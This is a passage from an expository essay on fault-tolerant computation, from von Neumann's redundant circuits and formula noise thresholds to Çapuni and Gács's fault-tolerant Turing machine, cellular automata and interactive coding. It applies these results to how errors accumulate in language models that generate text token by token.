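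A bundle also gets around the limit set by the last gate, since no single gate produces the answer. But whatever reads the bundle has to be more reliable than the gates. In *Reliable computation from contextual correlations*, Oestereich and Galvão (2018) mention a remedy that uses fewer resources but has the same requirement. If a circuit is right more often than wrong by a fixed margin, running it n times and taking the majority answer makes the error probability fall exponentially with n. This works only if the runs fail independently and the final count is free of errors.

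### Proofs and exact thresholds

Von Neumann's argument about bundles assumed, without proof, that his rewiring makes the wires at each vote statistically independent. He thought it plausible that most complicated rewirings would do this, and suggested one. According to *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*, Dobrushin and Ortyukov later made the result rigorous, including the logarithmic overhead. Pippenger gave an explicit construction, which *Oversquashing in GNNs through the lens of information contraction and graph expansion* (Banerjee, Karhadkar and colleagues, 2022) describes as using majority gates as "expanders". An expander is a network with few connections per node but many connections between every part and the rest. If the wires between two layers form a suitable expander, a small set of wrong wires can't outvote the right ones at many gates,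 wherever in the bundle the wrong wires are. The wires then don't need to be independent, but the proof still needs new faults to be rare in every layer.

Exact thresholds are known mainly for formulas. A formula is a circuit in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate, so the wiring forms a tree. It has to recompute an intermediate result each time it needs it, which keeps the errors on different branches independent. Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, proved that 1/6 is the exact threshold for formulas with three-input gates. Below 1/6, such formulas can compute every Boolean function with an error probability under a fixed bound less than ½. At 1/6 or above, this is impossible with any three-input gates.

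The impossibility proof reduces computing a function to preserving one bit. If a function depends on more than 3^(L−1) variables, at least one of them can reach the output only through L or more gates, because a tree of three-input gates has too few inputs closer to the output. The proof fixes the other variables at values for which the output depends on this one, so the formula must carry a single bit through at least L noisy gates. Hajek and Weller show that when ε ≥ 1/6, no choice of three-input gates does this better than majority votes, which fail at that noise level.

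To prove the positive half, they put many layers of votes between computing steps, so that the error probability on every wire gets very close to the level at which voting settles. They then use a computing gate that takes one copy of its first input and two copies of its second, and still gives the right answer more than half the time at that level of error. This requires every gate to fail with probability exactly ε, which they call being "reliably unreliable". If ε is only an upper limit and some gates do better, the highest noise level for which they could cite a proof was Pippenger's 0.08415. Better gates can hurt because the computing gate relies on a known level of error in its inputs. The lower figure is safer for comparisons with language models, whose fault rate surely varies from step to step. The number of gates also grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as Oestereich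 and Galvão note.

Evans and Schulman extended the exact threshold to formulas whose gates have any odd number k of inputs:

$$\beta_k = \frac12 - \frac{2^{k-2}}{k\binom{k-1}{(k-1)/2}}.$$

The highest error rate per gate that still allows reliable computation is 16.7% for gates with three inputs, 23.3% for five and 27.1% for seven, and it approaches 50% as the number of inputs grows. Votes over more inputs can tolerate noisier gates, provided that the faults remain independent.

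### How a signal fades along noisy paths

General circuits can reuse intermediate results, and for them the limits come from information theory. The relevant quantity is mutual information, the number of bits that one can learn about an input by looking at the output. Sun reproduces a proof, also due to Evans and Schulman, that a noisy gate passes on at most a fraction (1−2ε)² of the information that its noiseless result contained about an earlier input. Along a path of L gates, at most (1−2ε)^(2L) of a bit therefore survives, and the output can't contain more than the sum over all paths:

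$$I(X;Y) \le \sum_{\text{paths from } X \text{ to } Y} (1-2\varepsilon)^{2\,\times\,\text{length}}.$$

For the single line of 100 gates at ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 0.018 bits. To keep more information than this, a circuit needs more paths, which bundles provide. But if each gate has at most k inputs, at most k^d paths of length d lead to the output, so their total contribution is at most (k(1−2ε)²)^d. When k(1−2ε)² is less than 1, this bound goes to zero with depth, however the designer arranges the wires. For three-input gates, that happens above ε = 21.1%. Formulas already fail at 16.7%, and Hajek and Weller left open whether other circuits can do better, so these results place the threshold for circuits in general between 16.7% and 21.1%.

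The same bound shows that protecting a circuit against noise makes it slower as well as larger. With three-input gates and 5% noise, a reliable circuit for a function of very many variables needs at least about 24% more layers than a noiseless one. Von Neumann's method adds more layers than the bounds require. At ε = 0.001, Hajek and Weller calculate that about 31% of its layers are correcting layers, while the best lower bound they knew of was 0.2%.

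While the prompt remains in the context, every later pass of the model can read it directly, so there is always a path of length one. The bound therefore doesn't imply that a long generated text must gradually lose the information in its prompt. No theorem about circuits can establish whether the model makes good use of that path.

### Redundancy can't be avoided

Some functions require the logarithmic overhead of von Neumann's bundles, whatever the design. Dobrushin and Ortyukov claimed this in 1977, but their proof contained errors. Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis, in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks*, replaced the faulty part with new arguments and established the result for parity, the function that outputs 1 when the input has an odd number of 1s. Computing the parity of n bits takes about n gates without noise and on the order of n log n with it.

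Gács and Gál (1994) proved a more general lower bound in *Lower bounds for the complexity of reliable Boolean circuits with noisy gates*. The sensitivity s of a function is the largest number of bits in any one input that would each change the answer if flipped alone. A reliable circuit for a function with sensitivity s needs at least on the order of s log s gates if the gates fail independently with a fixed probability. For the parity of n bits, s equals n because flipping any bit changes the answer.

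A rough calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose each input bit feeds only m gates. All m gates fail together with probability $\varepsilon^m$, which can have the same effect on the rest of the circuit as flipping the bit. If all n bits matter, the expected number of such failures is $n\varepsilon^m$, so m must be at least about log n / log(1/ε) to keep it below one. For a million bits and ε = 0.01, that is only three gates per bit. The overhead is therefore unavoidable for sensitive functions but can be small in practice. Some functions largely avoid it because their sensitivity is low. For example, a function that uses 20 bits as an address to look up one of a million other bits has a sensitivity of 21.

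### More than two symbols

A token can take tens of thousands of values, rather than two like a bit. Tan, Ho and Chuang proved versions of the theorem for gates that work with q symbols. In their noise model, a gate fails with probability ε, and when it fails, each of the q−1 wrong symbols is equally likely. The restoring gate outputs the most common symbol among its k inputs and breaks ties by choosing the tied symbol that appears first.

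More symbols can help a lot, because wrong votes are then split among several symbols. As k grows, reliable computation becomes possible for any ε below (q−1)/q. At that error rate, all q symbols are equally likely, so the output gives no information about the right one. With 100 symbols, gates that are wrong 98% of the time could still compute reliably if enough of them could vote.

Small votes are a different matter. For three inputs and a prime number of symbols, the threshold is

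$$\frac{q-1}{q(q+1)},$$

which is 1/6 for two or three symbols, 13% for five, and roughly 1/q for large q. For a whole vocabulary this looks hopeless, but the threshold is strict in a particular way. It requires votes to restore the right symbol even when its initial lead is tiny, and with many symbols three such inputs usually all differ. Tan, Ho and Chuang note that stable states with mostly correct symbols can exist above it. The case of a very large alphabet is simple enough to work out. Two wrong copies then almost never agree, so a vote fails only if all three copies are wrong, or if two are wrong and the tie-break picks one of them, which happens two times out of three:

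$$x' = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)(2x^2 - x^3).$$

This equation has a stable low level of error for every ε below 1/5, a slightly higher limit than for bits. If ε = 0.01 and the error probability starts at 0.1, it falls to 0.029, then 0.012, and settles near 0.0102.

All of this depends on errors being spread evenly over the wrong symbols. Tan and colleagues describe this as the opposite extreme from noise that always produces the same wrong symbol. If a model nearly always writes 9 when it gets 3 plus 5 wrong, the vote is effectively between 8 and 9, and the threshold for three inputs returns to 1/6. Plausible mistakes are probably closer to this case than to evenly spread errors.

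Extra symbols can also help when the vocabulary is small, by marking errors. With two-input NAND gates on ordinary bits, the threshold for formulas is about 8.9%. Tan and colleagues add a third symbol, reserved for signalling errors, and show that two-input gates can then compute any Boolean function up to ε = 1/6. When a gate's two inputs disagree, there is no majority, but the gate can output the third symbol and leave the decision to a later gate that has more information.

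### What the construction relies on

Some of the conditions behind these results are explicit in the theorems, while others are so natural for circuits that they are easy to overlook:

- Each gate's faults are new and independent of the others. Suppose instead that all gates in a layer fail together 1% of the time. The whole bundle then flips at once, and the restoring layers faithfully preserve the wrong value. After 100 layers, a bundle of 10,000 wires is right with probability 57%, exactly like a single unprotected wire.
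- There are many copies, and they have separate histories. A running total that a model writes once is one copy. If the model repeats it by looking back at the first, this resembles splitting a wire, and a vote between the two adds nothing.
- A restoring step runs often enough to remove errors before they form a majority, and it has definite states to restore. For bits these are "nearly all 0" and "nearly all 1".
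- The wiring plan is correct and stays fixed. Noise can change the value on a wire, but it can't send the wire to the wrong gate or make the circuit skip a restoring layer.
- Every gate has a known rule for every combination of inputs, including combinations that occur only after an error, and follows it with the same reliability in all cases.

Von Neumann called the constant ε in the last condition unrealistic. He wrote that a component's failure probability may depend on its inputs, change with time and previous history, or differ from one component to the next. He didn't analyze that case. He also saw a danger in networks with feedback, where a gate's output can eventually return to the same gate. Errors may then become strongly correlated, and it is possible that such a machine "remembers its mistakes, so to speak, and thereafter perpetuates them".

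## Is there a theorem for a machine that reads back what it wrote?

Von Neumann's worry about machines that perpetuate their mistakes applies to language models, because each token they write becomes input for the next one. His theorem doesn't cover this case, since his circuits have no loops. A Turing machine is closer to a language model in this respect, because its head often returns to read symbols it wrote earlier on the tape. Çapuni and Gács proved in 2021 that such a machine can compute reliably despite faults. Their proof builds on older work about rows of simple cells that constantly read each other's states. A separate field studies conversations over a noisy line, where every message depends on earlier ones that may have been misheard.

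### A Turing machine with an unreliable head

Çapuni and Gács let faults affect only the head, because a single head couldn't keep up with a tape that decays everywhere. If each cell of a million-cell tape went bad with probability 0.1% at every step, about a thousand cells would go bad per step, while the head could repair only one or two. A fault can make the head write any symbol, enter any state or move the wrong way. Faults are no more likely to coincide than independent faults would be.

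Çapuni and Gács (2018), in *A Turing Machine Resisting Isolated Bursts Of Faults*, solved an easier problem, in which faults come in bursts of at most β steps with long fault-free intervals between them. Their machine simulates a fault-free one by dividing its tape into blocks of Q cells, called colonies, each of which represents one cell of the fault-free machine. The simplest way to protect a colony's contents is to write them three times, so a colony of 12 cells would store 0110 as 011001100110. The copies of each bit are four cells apart, so a burst that damages up to four neighbouring cells affects at most one copy of any bit, and a majority vote restores it.

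To carry out one step of the ideal machine, the head does the following:

1. It sweeps over the colony and decodes the stored symbol.
2. It computes the ideal machine's new symbol, new state and next move, and writes the result in a separate field of the colony's cells.
3. It repeats this work twice from the start and writes the results in two further fields.
4. It takes a majority vote of the three results, and only then replaces the stored information.
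5. It moves to the colony that represents the ideal machine's next cell.

Faults can also disrupt this routine, for instance by sending the head back to an earlier stage. Each cell therefore records its address within the colony and the number of the last sweep that passed over it. Neighbouring cells should have consecutive addresses and compatible sweep numbers, so damage shows up as a local inconsistency. The head zigzags to look for these inconsistencies. For every 18β steps of progress, it also goes back 22β steps and forward again, so it takes about 3.4 steps per step of progress. When it finds an inconsistency, it switches to a recovery mode that repairs the addresses and sweep numbers nearby.

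This machine is only a constant factor slower than the ideal one, but a longer burst of faults can ruin the computation. If faults are independent, such bursts are rare but will happen eventually. At ε = 0.01, for example, five faults in a row occur about once in ten billion steps.

### A hierarchy of simulated machines

The 2021 solution is to make the simulated machine fault-tolerant as well. The only physical machine, M₁, simulates a machine M₂, each of whose cells is a colony of M₁'s cells. A burst that is too large for M₁ to correct leaves a few colonies with the wrong contents, which amounts to a fault in M₂. M₂ runs the same program as M₁, so it corrects this fault with its own colonies, votes and zigzags. M₂ in turn simulates M₃, which corrects still larger bursts, and so on.

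This works because large bursts are extremely rare. A fault at the next level requires at least two bursts of the current level close together. If such a burst hits a given place with probability $p_k$, and there are about $N_k$ ways for two of them to be close enough, then roughly

$$p_{k+1} \approx N_k\,p_k^2.$$

With $p_1$ = 10⁻⁶ and $N_k$ fixed at 1,000, the probabilities at the next three levels are 10⁻⁹, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻²⁷. In the actual construction, $N_k$ grows because the colonies get larger at each level. Çapuni and Gács let the colony size grow in proportion to $2^{1.2^k}$ and show that the burst probability stays below $\varepsilon\cdot 2^{-1.5^{k-1}}$. The burst probability therefore falls much faster than the colony size grows. At level ten, $2^{1.2^k}$ is about 73, while the bound on the burst probability is about 3 × 10⁻¹² times ε.

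Von Neumann's bundles have to be wide enough for the length of the computation, so the designer must know that length in advance. The Turing machine avoids this requirement. If it hasn't finished after a certain number of steps, it moves its work up to the next level, where the colonies are larger and more reliable.

The theorem can be put as follows. Take a fault-free Turing machine that writes a one-symbol answer at step t on an input of n symbols. If the fault rate ε is low enough, a fault-tolerant machine can do the same job, provided that its input comes in a redundant code with blocks whose size is a power of log n. At any time after

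$$t\,(\log t)^{\alpha\log\log t},$$

where α is a constant, its output cell contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − O(ε). In other words, the error probability is at most a constant multiple of ε, however large t is. This applies to each moment separately. A recent burst may have spoiled the output cell just when someone reads it, although the machine will normally repair the cell afterwards.

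Later in the paper, Çapuni and Gács estimate a slowdown factor of (log t)^(10 log log log t), which is smaller than the one in the theorem. With logarithms to base 2 and constants left out, this is still about 3 × 10²⁷ for a computation of a million steps. They think the extra space can be reduced to a constant factor, but they don't know how to reduce the time overhead significantly. The theorem shows that a serial machine can be reliable in principle, but the construction is too slow to use.

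### When the head lands in misleading text

Much of the proof deals with a rare event in which a large group of faults arbitrarily rewrites a long stretch of tape and leaves the head in the middle of it. In the worst case, the stretch consists of orderly colonies that belong to another computation. Their addresses and sweep numbers all match, so zigzagging detects no error and the head continues the wrong computation.

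Çapuni and Gács give an example with several such stretches side by side, each internally consistent but unrelated to its neighbours. As the head is about to turn back at the edge of one stretch, a small burst pushes it across the border, and it continues the computation it finds there. To keep the head from being trapped this way, they add a rule called feathering: if the head turns back at a cell, it must go past that cell the next time it reaches it. The program also guarantees that the head leaves any area of limited size within a limited time, as long as no new large burst interferes.

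Repeated passes over the damaged stretch then rebuild its cells and their order, but not the information they held. A higher level of the hierarchy restores that information, because at that level the whole stretch is only a few wrong cells in a larger redundant code. Recovery therefore depends on undamaged tape outside the misleading stretch and on a fixed program whose goal isn't set by the tape it is reading.

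If the required memory is known in advance, a ring-shaped tape of that size would avoid most of this trouble. The head moves right at every step unless a fault interferes, so the machine can't get trapped for long. Each trip around the ring can simulate one update of a row of cells, and some rows of cells are known to be fault-tolerant.

### Keeping one bit in a row of cells

A cellular automaton is an array of identical cells, each of which updates its state based on its current state and those of its neighbours. In the noisy version, every cell sometimes enters a wrong state. All stored information decays, unlike on the Turing machine's tape, but all the cells can make repairs at the same time.

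Suppose a long row of cells has to store one bit, as all 0s or all 1s. The obvious rule is for each cell to take the majority value among itself and its two neighbours. This corrects a single wrong cell. But if noise creates an island of ten 1s among the 0s, the cell at either end of the island is 1 and has one neighbour that is 1, so it stays 1 and the island doesn't shrink on its own. Gács (2023) explains in *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* that noise makes the island's two ends wander at random. The expected time until they meet is infinite, and many new islands appear in the meantime. Eventually the row retains no trace of the original bit.

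The mathematician Andrei Toom found a simple solution for a two-dimensional grid. Each cell takes the majority value among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. Cells along the north-eastern edge of an island then have two neighbours outside it, so they switch back, and the edge moves inward at a constant speed. Simulations suggest that this works up to a noise level of about 6%, and it withstands small noise even if all errors favour the same wrong value. A majority vote over a cell and all four of its neighbours, however, lets large islands grow when the noise has a consistent bias. Language models' mistakes probably have such biases too, as the last section suggested for wrong sums.

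Gács (1986), in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, constructed an infinite one-dimensional row of cells that can keep a bit and carry out any computation, even though noise can turn any local state into any other with positive probability. This refuted the positive-rates conjecture, which many researchers had believed and which held that an infinite row under such noise eventually loses all information about its starting state. *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* (Gács, 2018) extended the result to cells that update at random times instead of all together.

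Both constructions are very elaborate because correcting a long island requires information from far away. At the island's left end, there are 0s on one side and 1s on the other, and nothing nearby shows which are original. The information has to travel through noisy cells, so it needs protection on the way. Gács protected it by giving the cells addresses and roles, grouping them into colonies, and having the colonies simulate a more reliable row, which simulated another, and so on. Çapuni and Gács later adapted this hierarchy for their Turing machine.

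Von Neumann's circuits keep their organisation in the wiring, which he assumed to be free of errors. In a uniform row, the organisation exists only in "software", as Gács put it in 1986. Noise can corrupt the states that make up this software, so the row has to keep repairing the structure that makes repair possible. In a later paper of about 160 pages, Gács remarked that keeping a single bit in one dimension seems to require all the organisation needed for reliable computation in general. In 2023 he still described finding a simpler example as an open challenge.

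A finite row can't keep its bit forever, because some combination of errors will eventually erase everything. With n cells, the longest it can keep the bit is exponential in n. That may be long enough in practice, but a guarantee for computations of any length requires memory that can grow.

### Conversations over a noisy line

*Coding for Interactive Communication* (Gelles, 2015) gives the example of two people playing chess by telephone. Bob says "B2 to B4", but Alice hears "D2 to D4". From then on, each chooses moves based on a board that differs from the other's. An autoregressive model has a similar problem when it builds on a wrong token.

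An ordinary error-correcting code protects one long message that the sender knows in full. The players could encode and send each other a complete strategy, but it would have to cover more than 10⁴⁰ positions. They could instead protect each move separately, but then noise that ruined a single move would ruin the game. Leonard Schulman's *Coding for interactive communication* (1996) showed that on a line with random noise, any conversation has a reliable version that is longer only by a constant factor.

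Gelles describes a simple scheme based on backing up. Alice and Bob each keep a transcript of their conversation. In every round, they exchange the next message, along with the length of each transcript and a short fingerprint of it, which will almost certainly differ if the transcripts differ. If the lengths and fingerprints match, they add the message to their transcripts. Otherwise, whoever has the longer transcript deletes its last entry, or both do if the lengths are equal. They keep backing up until their transcripts agree, then continue from that point.

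The proof that this works tracks a single number. Let m be the number of entries from the start that are correct in both transcripts, let a and b be the lengths of the two transcripts, and let

$$\varphi = 3m - a - b.$$

A round without noise increases φ by at least 1. Either both players add a correct entry, which changes φ by 3 − 2 = 1, or at least one of them deletes an entry beyond the shared correct part. A corrupted round decreases φ by at most 3. Suppose noise corrupts 10% of the 10,000 transmissions in 5,000 rounds. At most 1,000 rounds are corrupted, so the final φ is at least 4,000 − 3,000 = 1,000. Neither transcript can be shorter than m, so m is at least φ, and the players have completed at least 1,000 rounds of the original conversation. This calculation ignores the small chance that two different transcripts have the same fingerprint. The scheme tolerates any fraction of corrupted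 transmissions below one eighth.

Schulman also devised tree codes, which correct earlier errors without deleting anything. Each symbol depends on everything the sender has said so far. If two histories diverge at some step, their symbols differ in at least a fixed fraction of the later positions. Suppose this fraction is 90% and Alice has had Bob's history wrong for the last 100 rounds. Then at least 90 of the symbols Bob sent in those rounds conflict with her version, and it can remain the best match only if noise has corrupted at least 45 of them. Enough correct transmissions in later rounds will therefore correct an earlier decoding mistake, as *Noisy Interactive Quantum Communication* (2013) explains. Messages that a player sent because of a misunderstanding stay in the record, but both players ignore them once they can tell which branch of the conversation is right.

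*The Rate-Immediacy Barrier in Explicit Tree Code Constructions* (2025) notes that Schulman gave three proofs that good tree codes exist. Writing one down is harder, and *On Decoding Cohen-Haeupler-Schulman Tree Codes* (Narayanan and Weidner, 2019) called an explicit construction with a fixed alphabet an outstanding open problem.

Schulman's first scheme for adversarial noise let such conversations tolerate errors in up to 1/240 of all symbols. Braverman and Rao, in *Towards Coding for Maximum Errors in Interactive Communication*, raised this to just under 1/4 with a larger alphabet and just under 1/8 with single bits. The 2019 version of Gelles's survey still described the exact limit for bits as open, between 1/8 and 1/6.

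If the order of speaking is fixed in advance, no scheme can tolerate corruption of 1/4 of the symbols. Suppose Alice sends at most half of all symbols and wants to tell Bob whether her input is 0 or 1. If it is 0, the adversary replaces the first half of her symbols with those she would have sent for 1. If it is 1, the adversary replaces the second half with those she sends when the input is 0. Bob receives the same symbols either way and can only guess, yet the adversary has changed at most a quarter of the total. *Optimal Error Rates for Interactive Coding I* (Ghaffari, Haeupler and Sudan, 2013) studies parties who decide who speaks next based on the conversation so far, which lets a scheme exceed 1/4. The limit rises to 1/2 if the two sides share a random string that the adversary doesn't know.

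These results limit only the total number of errors. An adversary can place the errors wherever they do the most damage, so they don't have to be independent. But the results also assume that noise affects only the line between Alice and Bob, whose memories, reasoning and fingerprint checks are perfect. When a language model continues a text, there is no such reliable party, because the component that makes the errors also has to detect them.

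### How a transformer compares

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use attention to draw on any part of the context when they produce a token. They differ from the machines in these theorems in several ways, some of which make reliability easier to achieve.

| Feature | Machines in the theorems | Transformer | Effect on reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier text | The Turing machine can overwrite its tape | The model can only add tokens | Mixed: correct text is safe, but wrong text stays |
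| Reach | A head or cell reads only what is next to it | Each pass can read the whole context | Helps repair, but also spreads errors |
| Input | Needs a redundant code | Plain prompt that faults can't damage | Helps while the prompt is in the context |
| Program | Fixed, with a known rule for every case | Fixed weights with a learned rule | Hurts where the learned rule is wrong |
| Code and repair | Designed in at every level | No designed code or repair procedure | Hurts |

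Append-only text is less of a handicap than it may seem, because a new token can't change an old one, whereas a misplaced head on a Turing machine's tape can destroy correct results from long ago. The writing position can't get lost either, since the software always adds exactly one token per step at the end. The difficulty is that errors stay in the context after they are corrected. If it contains both "9" and "correction: the total is 8", every later pass has to use the 8. The theorems' machine either overwrites the wrong value or marks cells so that the current ones can be identified by a fixed rule.

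In principle, a transformer could imitate the ring-shaped tape. It could write the states of a row of m cells as m tokens, then their next states as another m tokens, and so on. Each token would depend on three tokens about m places back, and nothing would need overwriting. If the model applied Gács's rule at every step, and its faults were rare and independent enough, his 1986 theorem would apply. Since attention isn't limited to neighbouring positions, the tokens could also represent a grid, where Toom's much simpler rule works. Gács and John Reif used that rule to build a reliable three-dimensional computer, in which the number of copies needed of each symbol grows as the square of the logarithm of the computation's size. For 1,000 cells and 1,000 steps, that is on the order of 400 copies. So fault tolerance is possible in principle even when text is append-only and generated one token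 at a time. But ordinary generated text has no such layout, and a language model doesn't follow such a rule.

The same reach means that a wrong token in a transformer's context can affect every later step for as long as it stays there. By contrast, a gate in a circuit reads only a few wires, and damage on a distant part of a Turing machine's tape has no effect until the head gets there. A transformer may also attend to the wrong place and copy an outdated total when the current one is available. This counts as a reading fault, even though the stored text is intact.

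A model can reread its prompt, which is a clear advantage over the machine of Çapuni and Gács. Their machine needs a coded input partly because its head might destroy information the first time it reads it. Rereading the prompt protects only the input, however. After 10,000 additions, the running total exists only in the generated text, and recovering it from the prompt means redoing all the additions.

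The maximum context size also limits how long information about the prompt can last. If the prompt has fallen out of the context and every token has a positive probability at every step, as in ordinary sampling at temperatures above zero, the remaining text behaves like a finite row of noisy cells. It loses all information about the prompt if generation goes on long enough. Good organisation could delay this loss for a time exponential in the context size. Software that always keeps the prompt in the context would preserve the instructions, but partial results stored only in the generated text would still eventually be lost.

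Redundancy can't make up for a wrong rule in the weights. Every level of Çapuni and Gács's hierarchy runs the same program, so a mistake in it would reappear at each level, and doing the work three times would repeat the same wrong result. Their program also specifies what to do with damaged tape, and much of its complexity comes from such cases. A language model's response to a damaged context depends on what it learned in training, including whether it learned to repair mistakes.

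The missing code is probably the biggest disadvantage. On the reliable machine's tape, addresses and sweep numbers turn most faults into visible inconsistencies. Ordinary text has some redundancy too, which makes a misspelt word or an unclosed bracket easy to spot, but it is often missing where it matters most in a calculation. Çapuni and Gács see no reasonable way to make counter machines compute reliably. These machines keep their data in a few whole numbers, which a fault can raise or lower by 1. The difficulty is probably that every number is a valid value, so a wrong count looks just like a right one. A running total written once has the same weakness. If it has a 9 in place of an 8, only adding the numbers again can reveal the mistake.

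A prompt can ask the model to write each total three times and compare the copies. This helps only if the model recalculates the total each time instead of copying its first answer. The repair procedure would also be "software" in Gács's sense. The instruction stays intact in the prompt, but it helps only while the model keeps following it, including when its earlier work contains errors.

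## How independent must the errors be?

Von Neumann assumed that every gate fails independently of all the others. Language models clearly don't make mistakes this way, since one wrong total leads to the next. But later theorems need much less than independence. The condition that Çapuni and Gács use for their Turing machine is short enough to state in full. Let Noise be the random set of steps at which a fault occurs. The noise is ε-bounded if, for every finite set A of steps,

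$$P(A \subseteq \text{Noise}) \le \varepsilon^{|A|},$$

where |A| is the number of steps in A. So any given step is faulty with probability at most ε, any given pair of steps are both faulty with probability at most ε², and so on. Independent faults at rate ε meet these limits exactly. The condition sets no lower limit, so the fault rate may vary from step to step as long as it stays low. It also doesn't restrict what a fault does, so the wrong value can be the most harmful one possible.

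This is enough because redundancy fails only when many faults coincide. For example, in a bundle of 10,000 gates with ε = 0.01, there are fewer than 55⁵⁰⁰ ways to choose 500 gates, and the gates in each choice all fail together with probability at most 0.01⁵⁰⁰. The probability that 500 or more gates fail is therefore at most 0.55⁵⁰⁰, which is less than 1 in 10¹²⁹.

### A bound that holds after every history

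A language model produces its tokens in order, so it's more natural to use the conditional fault rate, which is the probability of a fault at the next step given everything before it. If this rate is at most ε after every possible history, the noise is ε-bounded.

The proof takes a few lines. Let A consist of the steps $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_k$, and write $F_i$ for a fault at step $t_i$. By the chain rule of probability,

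$$P(A \subseteq \text{Noise}) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_k \mid F_1,\dots,F_{k-1}).$$

Each factor is an average of the conditional fault rate over all histories that contain the earlier faults. These rates are all at most ε, so each factor is at most ε, and the product of the k factors is at most εᵏ.

The proof allows a model's fault rate to vary and to depend on what came before, provided that the rate never exceeds ε.

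But "every history" includes the badly corrupted ones, and the proof relies on them most, since its last factor is the fault probability of a model that has already failed k−1 times. Suppose a model has a fault rate of 0.1% after a correct step and 50% directly after a faulty one. Over a long text, only 0.2% of its steps are faulty. But once a fault has occurred, each further fault in a row only halves the probability of the run, so long runs are too common for the noise to be ε-bounded with any ε below 0.5. Someone who measured the fault rate on mostly correct text would get about 0.1% and miss the much higher rate after a fault.

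The lemma gives a sufficient condition, and noise can be ε-bounded without it. Suppose steps come in groups of k that fail together with probability p and otherwise all succeed, and that different groups are independent. After the first fault in a group, the next one is certain. The noise is still ε-bounded, but with

$$\varepsilon = p^{1/k}.$$

If p is one in a million, ε is 0.1% for groups of two, 1% for groups of three, 10% for groups of six and 87% for groups of a hundred. The theorems therefore allow small clusters of faults if they are rare enough, but not clusters of unlimited size.

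Two papers from October 2026 also set conditions on this conditional rate, but only for histories without errors. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (Pakniyat, 2026) assumes that after every correct history, the next claim in a text is wrong with probability at least α. The probability that the first M claims are all correct is then at most (1−α)ᴹ, much as in LeCun's formula. Pakniyat leaves estimating α for real models to future work.

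Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, assume an upper limit instead. In their scheme, a model proposes a step, a checker accepts or rejects it, and the model tries again after a rejection. To guarantee that all N steps are right with probability 1−δ, the error rate among accepted steps has to be below

$$1-(1-\delta)^{1/N}.$$

For δ = 5%, this is about 0.05% for 100 steps and 0.000005% for a million. The tolerable rate shrinks as the task gets longer because the guarantee doesn't rely on anything going right after a wrong step is accepted. A threshold can stay the same at every length only if the model also behaves predictably after its own mistakes.

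### Which rule applies after a mistake?

The condition limits only the rate of new faults, so errors can depend on the past to any degree. In the running total from the first section, the mistaken 9 led to the 11, but if the rule is to add the next number to the last total, only the 9 counts as a fault.

The transition table of Çapuni and Gács settles the rule for every configuration, including damaged ones, whereas a task description for a language model usually covers only correct contexts. The two rules from the first section agree until something goes wrong:

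| Rule | Next total after 3, 8 (adding 2) | Next total after 3, 9 (adding 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Continue consistently: add the next number to the last total | 10 | 11 |
| Return to the truth: add up all the numbers so far | 10 | 10 |

No test on correct contexts can therefore show which rule a model follows.

Under the continuing rule, the fault rate may well be low after every history, but once the total is off by one, every later total is off by one too, however carefully the model adds. The recovery rate is zero, as in LeCun's argument. Under the returning rule, one correct step removes the mistake, so that step is a restoring step. But each step has to add up a longer list than the last, which probably makes faults more likely as the text grows, and in that case no fixed ε bounds the fault rate.

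A redundant layout can avoid this. Suppose the text carries three running totals, each calculated separately, and each step adds the next number to the majority value of the three latest totals. If the correct total is 8 and the next number is 2, totals of 8, 9 and 8 give the correct answer, 10, but 9, 9 and 8 give 11. The rule recovers the correct total only from mildly corrupted contexts, but the work per step stays the same.

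For a run of limited length, the fault rate needs to stay below ε only while the text can still be repaired. Once two of the three totals are wrong, the computation has failed, and the model's later behavior hardly matters. The machine of Çapuni and Gács has to recover from damage of any size, so its fault rate must stay below ε however damaged the text is. In either case, the model has to remain reliable in contexts that contain at least some mistakes.

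### When errors raise the fault rate

To see how much feedback redundancy can absorb, we can modify the voting equation for three-input majority gates. The numbers here are only an illustration and don't come from a language model. Let x be the fraction of wires that are wrong, and let each gate's fault rate be ε + cx instead of ε. If c = 0.5 and 10% of the wires are wrong, for example, the fault rate is 5 percentage points higher than it would be with perfect inputs. After the next layer of votes, the wrong fraction is

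$$x' = (\varepsilon + cx) + \bigl(1-2(\varepsilon+cx)\bigr)(3x^2-2x^3).$$

With ε = 0.01, repeated voting gives the following results.

| Feedback c | Wrong fraction in the long run, from a good start | Largest wrong fraction at the start from which voting recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | just under 50% |
| 0.2 | 1.3% | just under 50% |
| 0.4 | 1.8% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 26% |
| 0.6 | 3.2% | 16% |
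| 0.7 | 50% | none |

Weak feedback does little harm until c = 0.31, where the fault rate in a half-wrong bundle reaches 1/6, the threshold for three-input votes. Above this value, whether a bundle recovers depends on how many of its wires are already wrong. At c = 0.5, a bundle with 20% of its wires wrong recovers, while one with 30% wrong deteriorates until half are wrong and no information is left.

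At c ≈ 0.68, the low-error state disappears, and even a perfect bundle drifts until half its wires are wrong. Just before this happens, about 6.8% of the wires are wrong and the fault rate is about 5.6%, far below the threshold of 1/6. So how steeply the fault rate rises with the number of errors matters as much as whether it is below the threshold under normal conditions.

The drift can also be slow. At c = 0.7, a bundle that starts out perfect has fewer than 10% of its wires wrong after 40 layers, but about 49% after 65. A test that stopped at layer 40 would show a moderate error rate and no sign of collapse.

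Liu and colleagues describe a harsher kind of feedback in an appendix. They assume that every earlier failure adds to the failure probability $q_t$ of step t:

$$q_t \approx \bar q + c\sum_{j<t} q_j, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q_t \approx \bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}.$$

Here $\bar q$ is the probability that a step fails when all earlier steps were correct. With $\bar q$ = 0.1% and c = 0.01, the failure probability is 0.27% at step 100 and 14% at step 500. It would pass 100% shortly before step 700, so the approximation breaks down before then. Liu and colleagues present the approximation as a qualitative picture and haven't fitted it to data.

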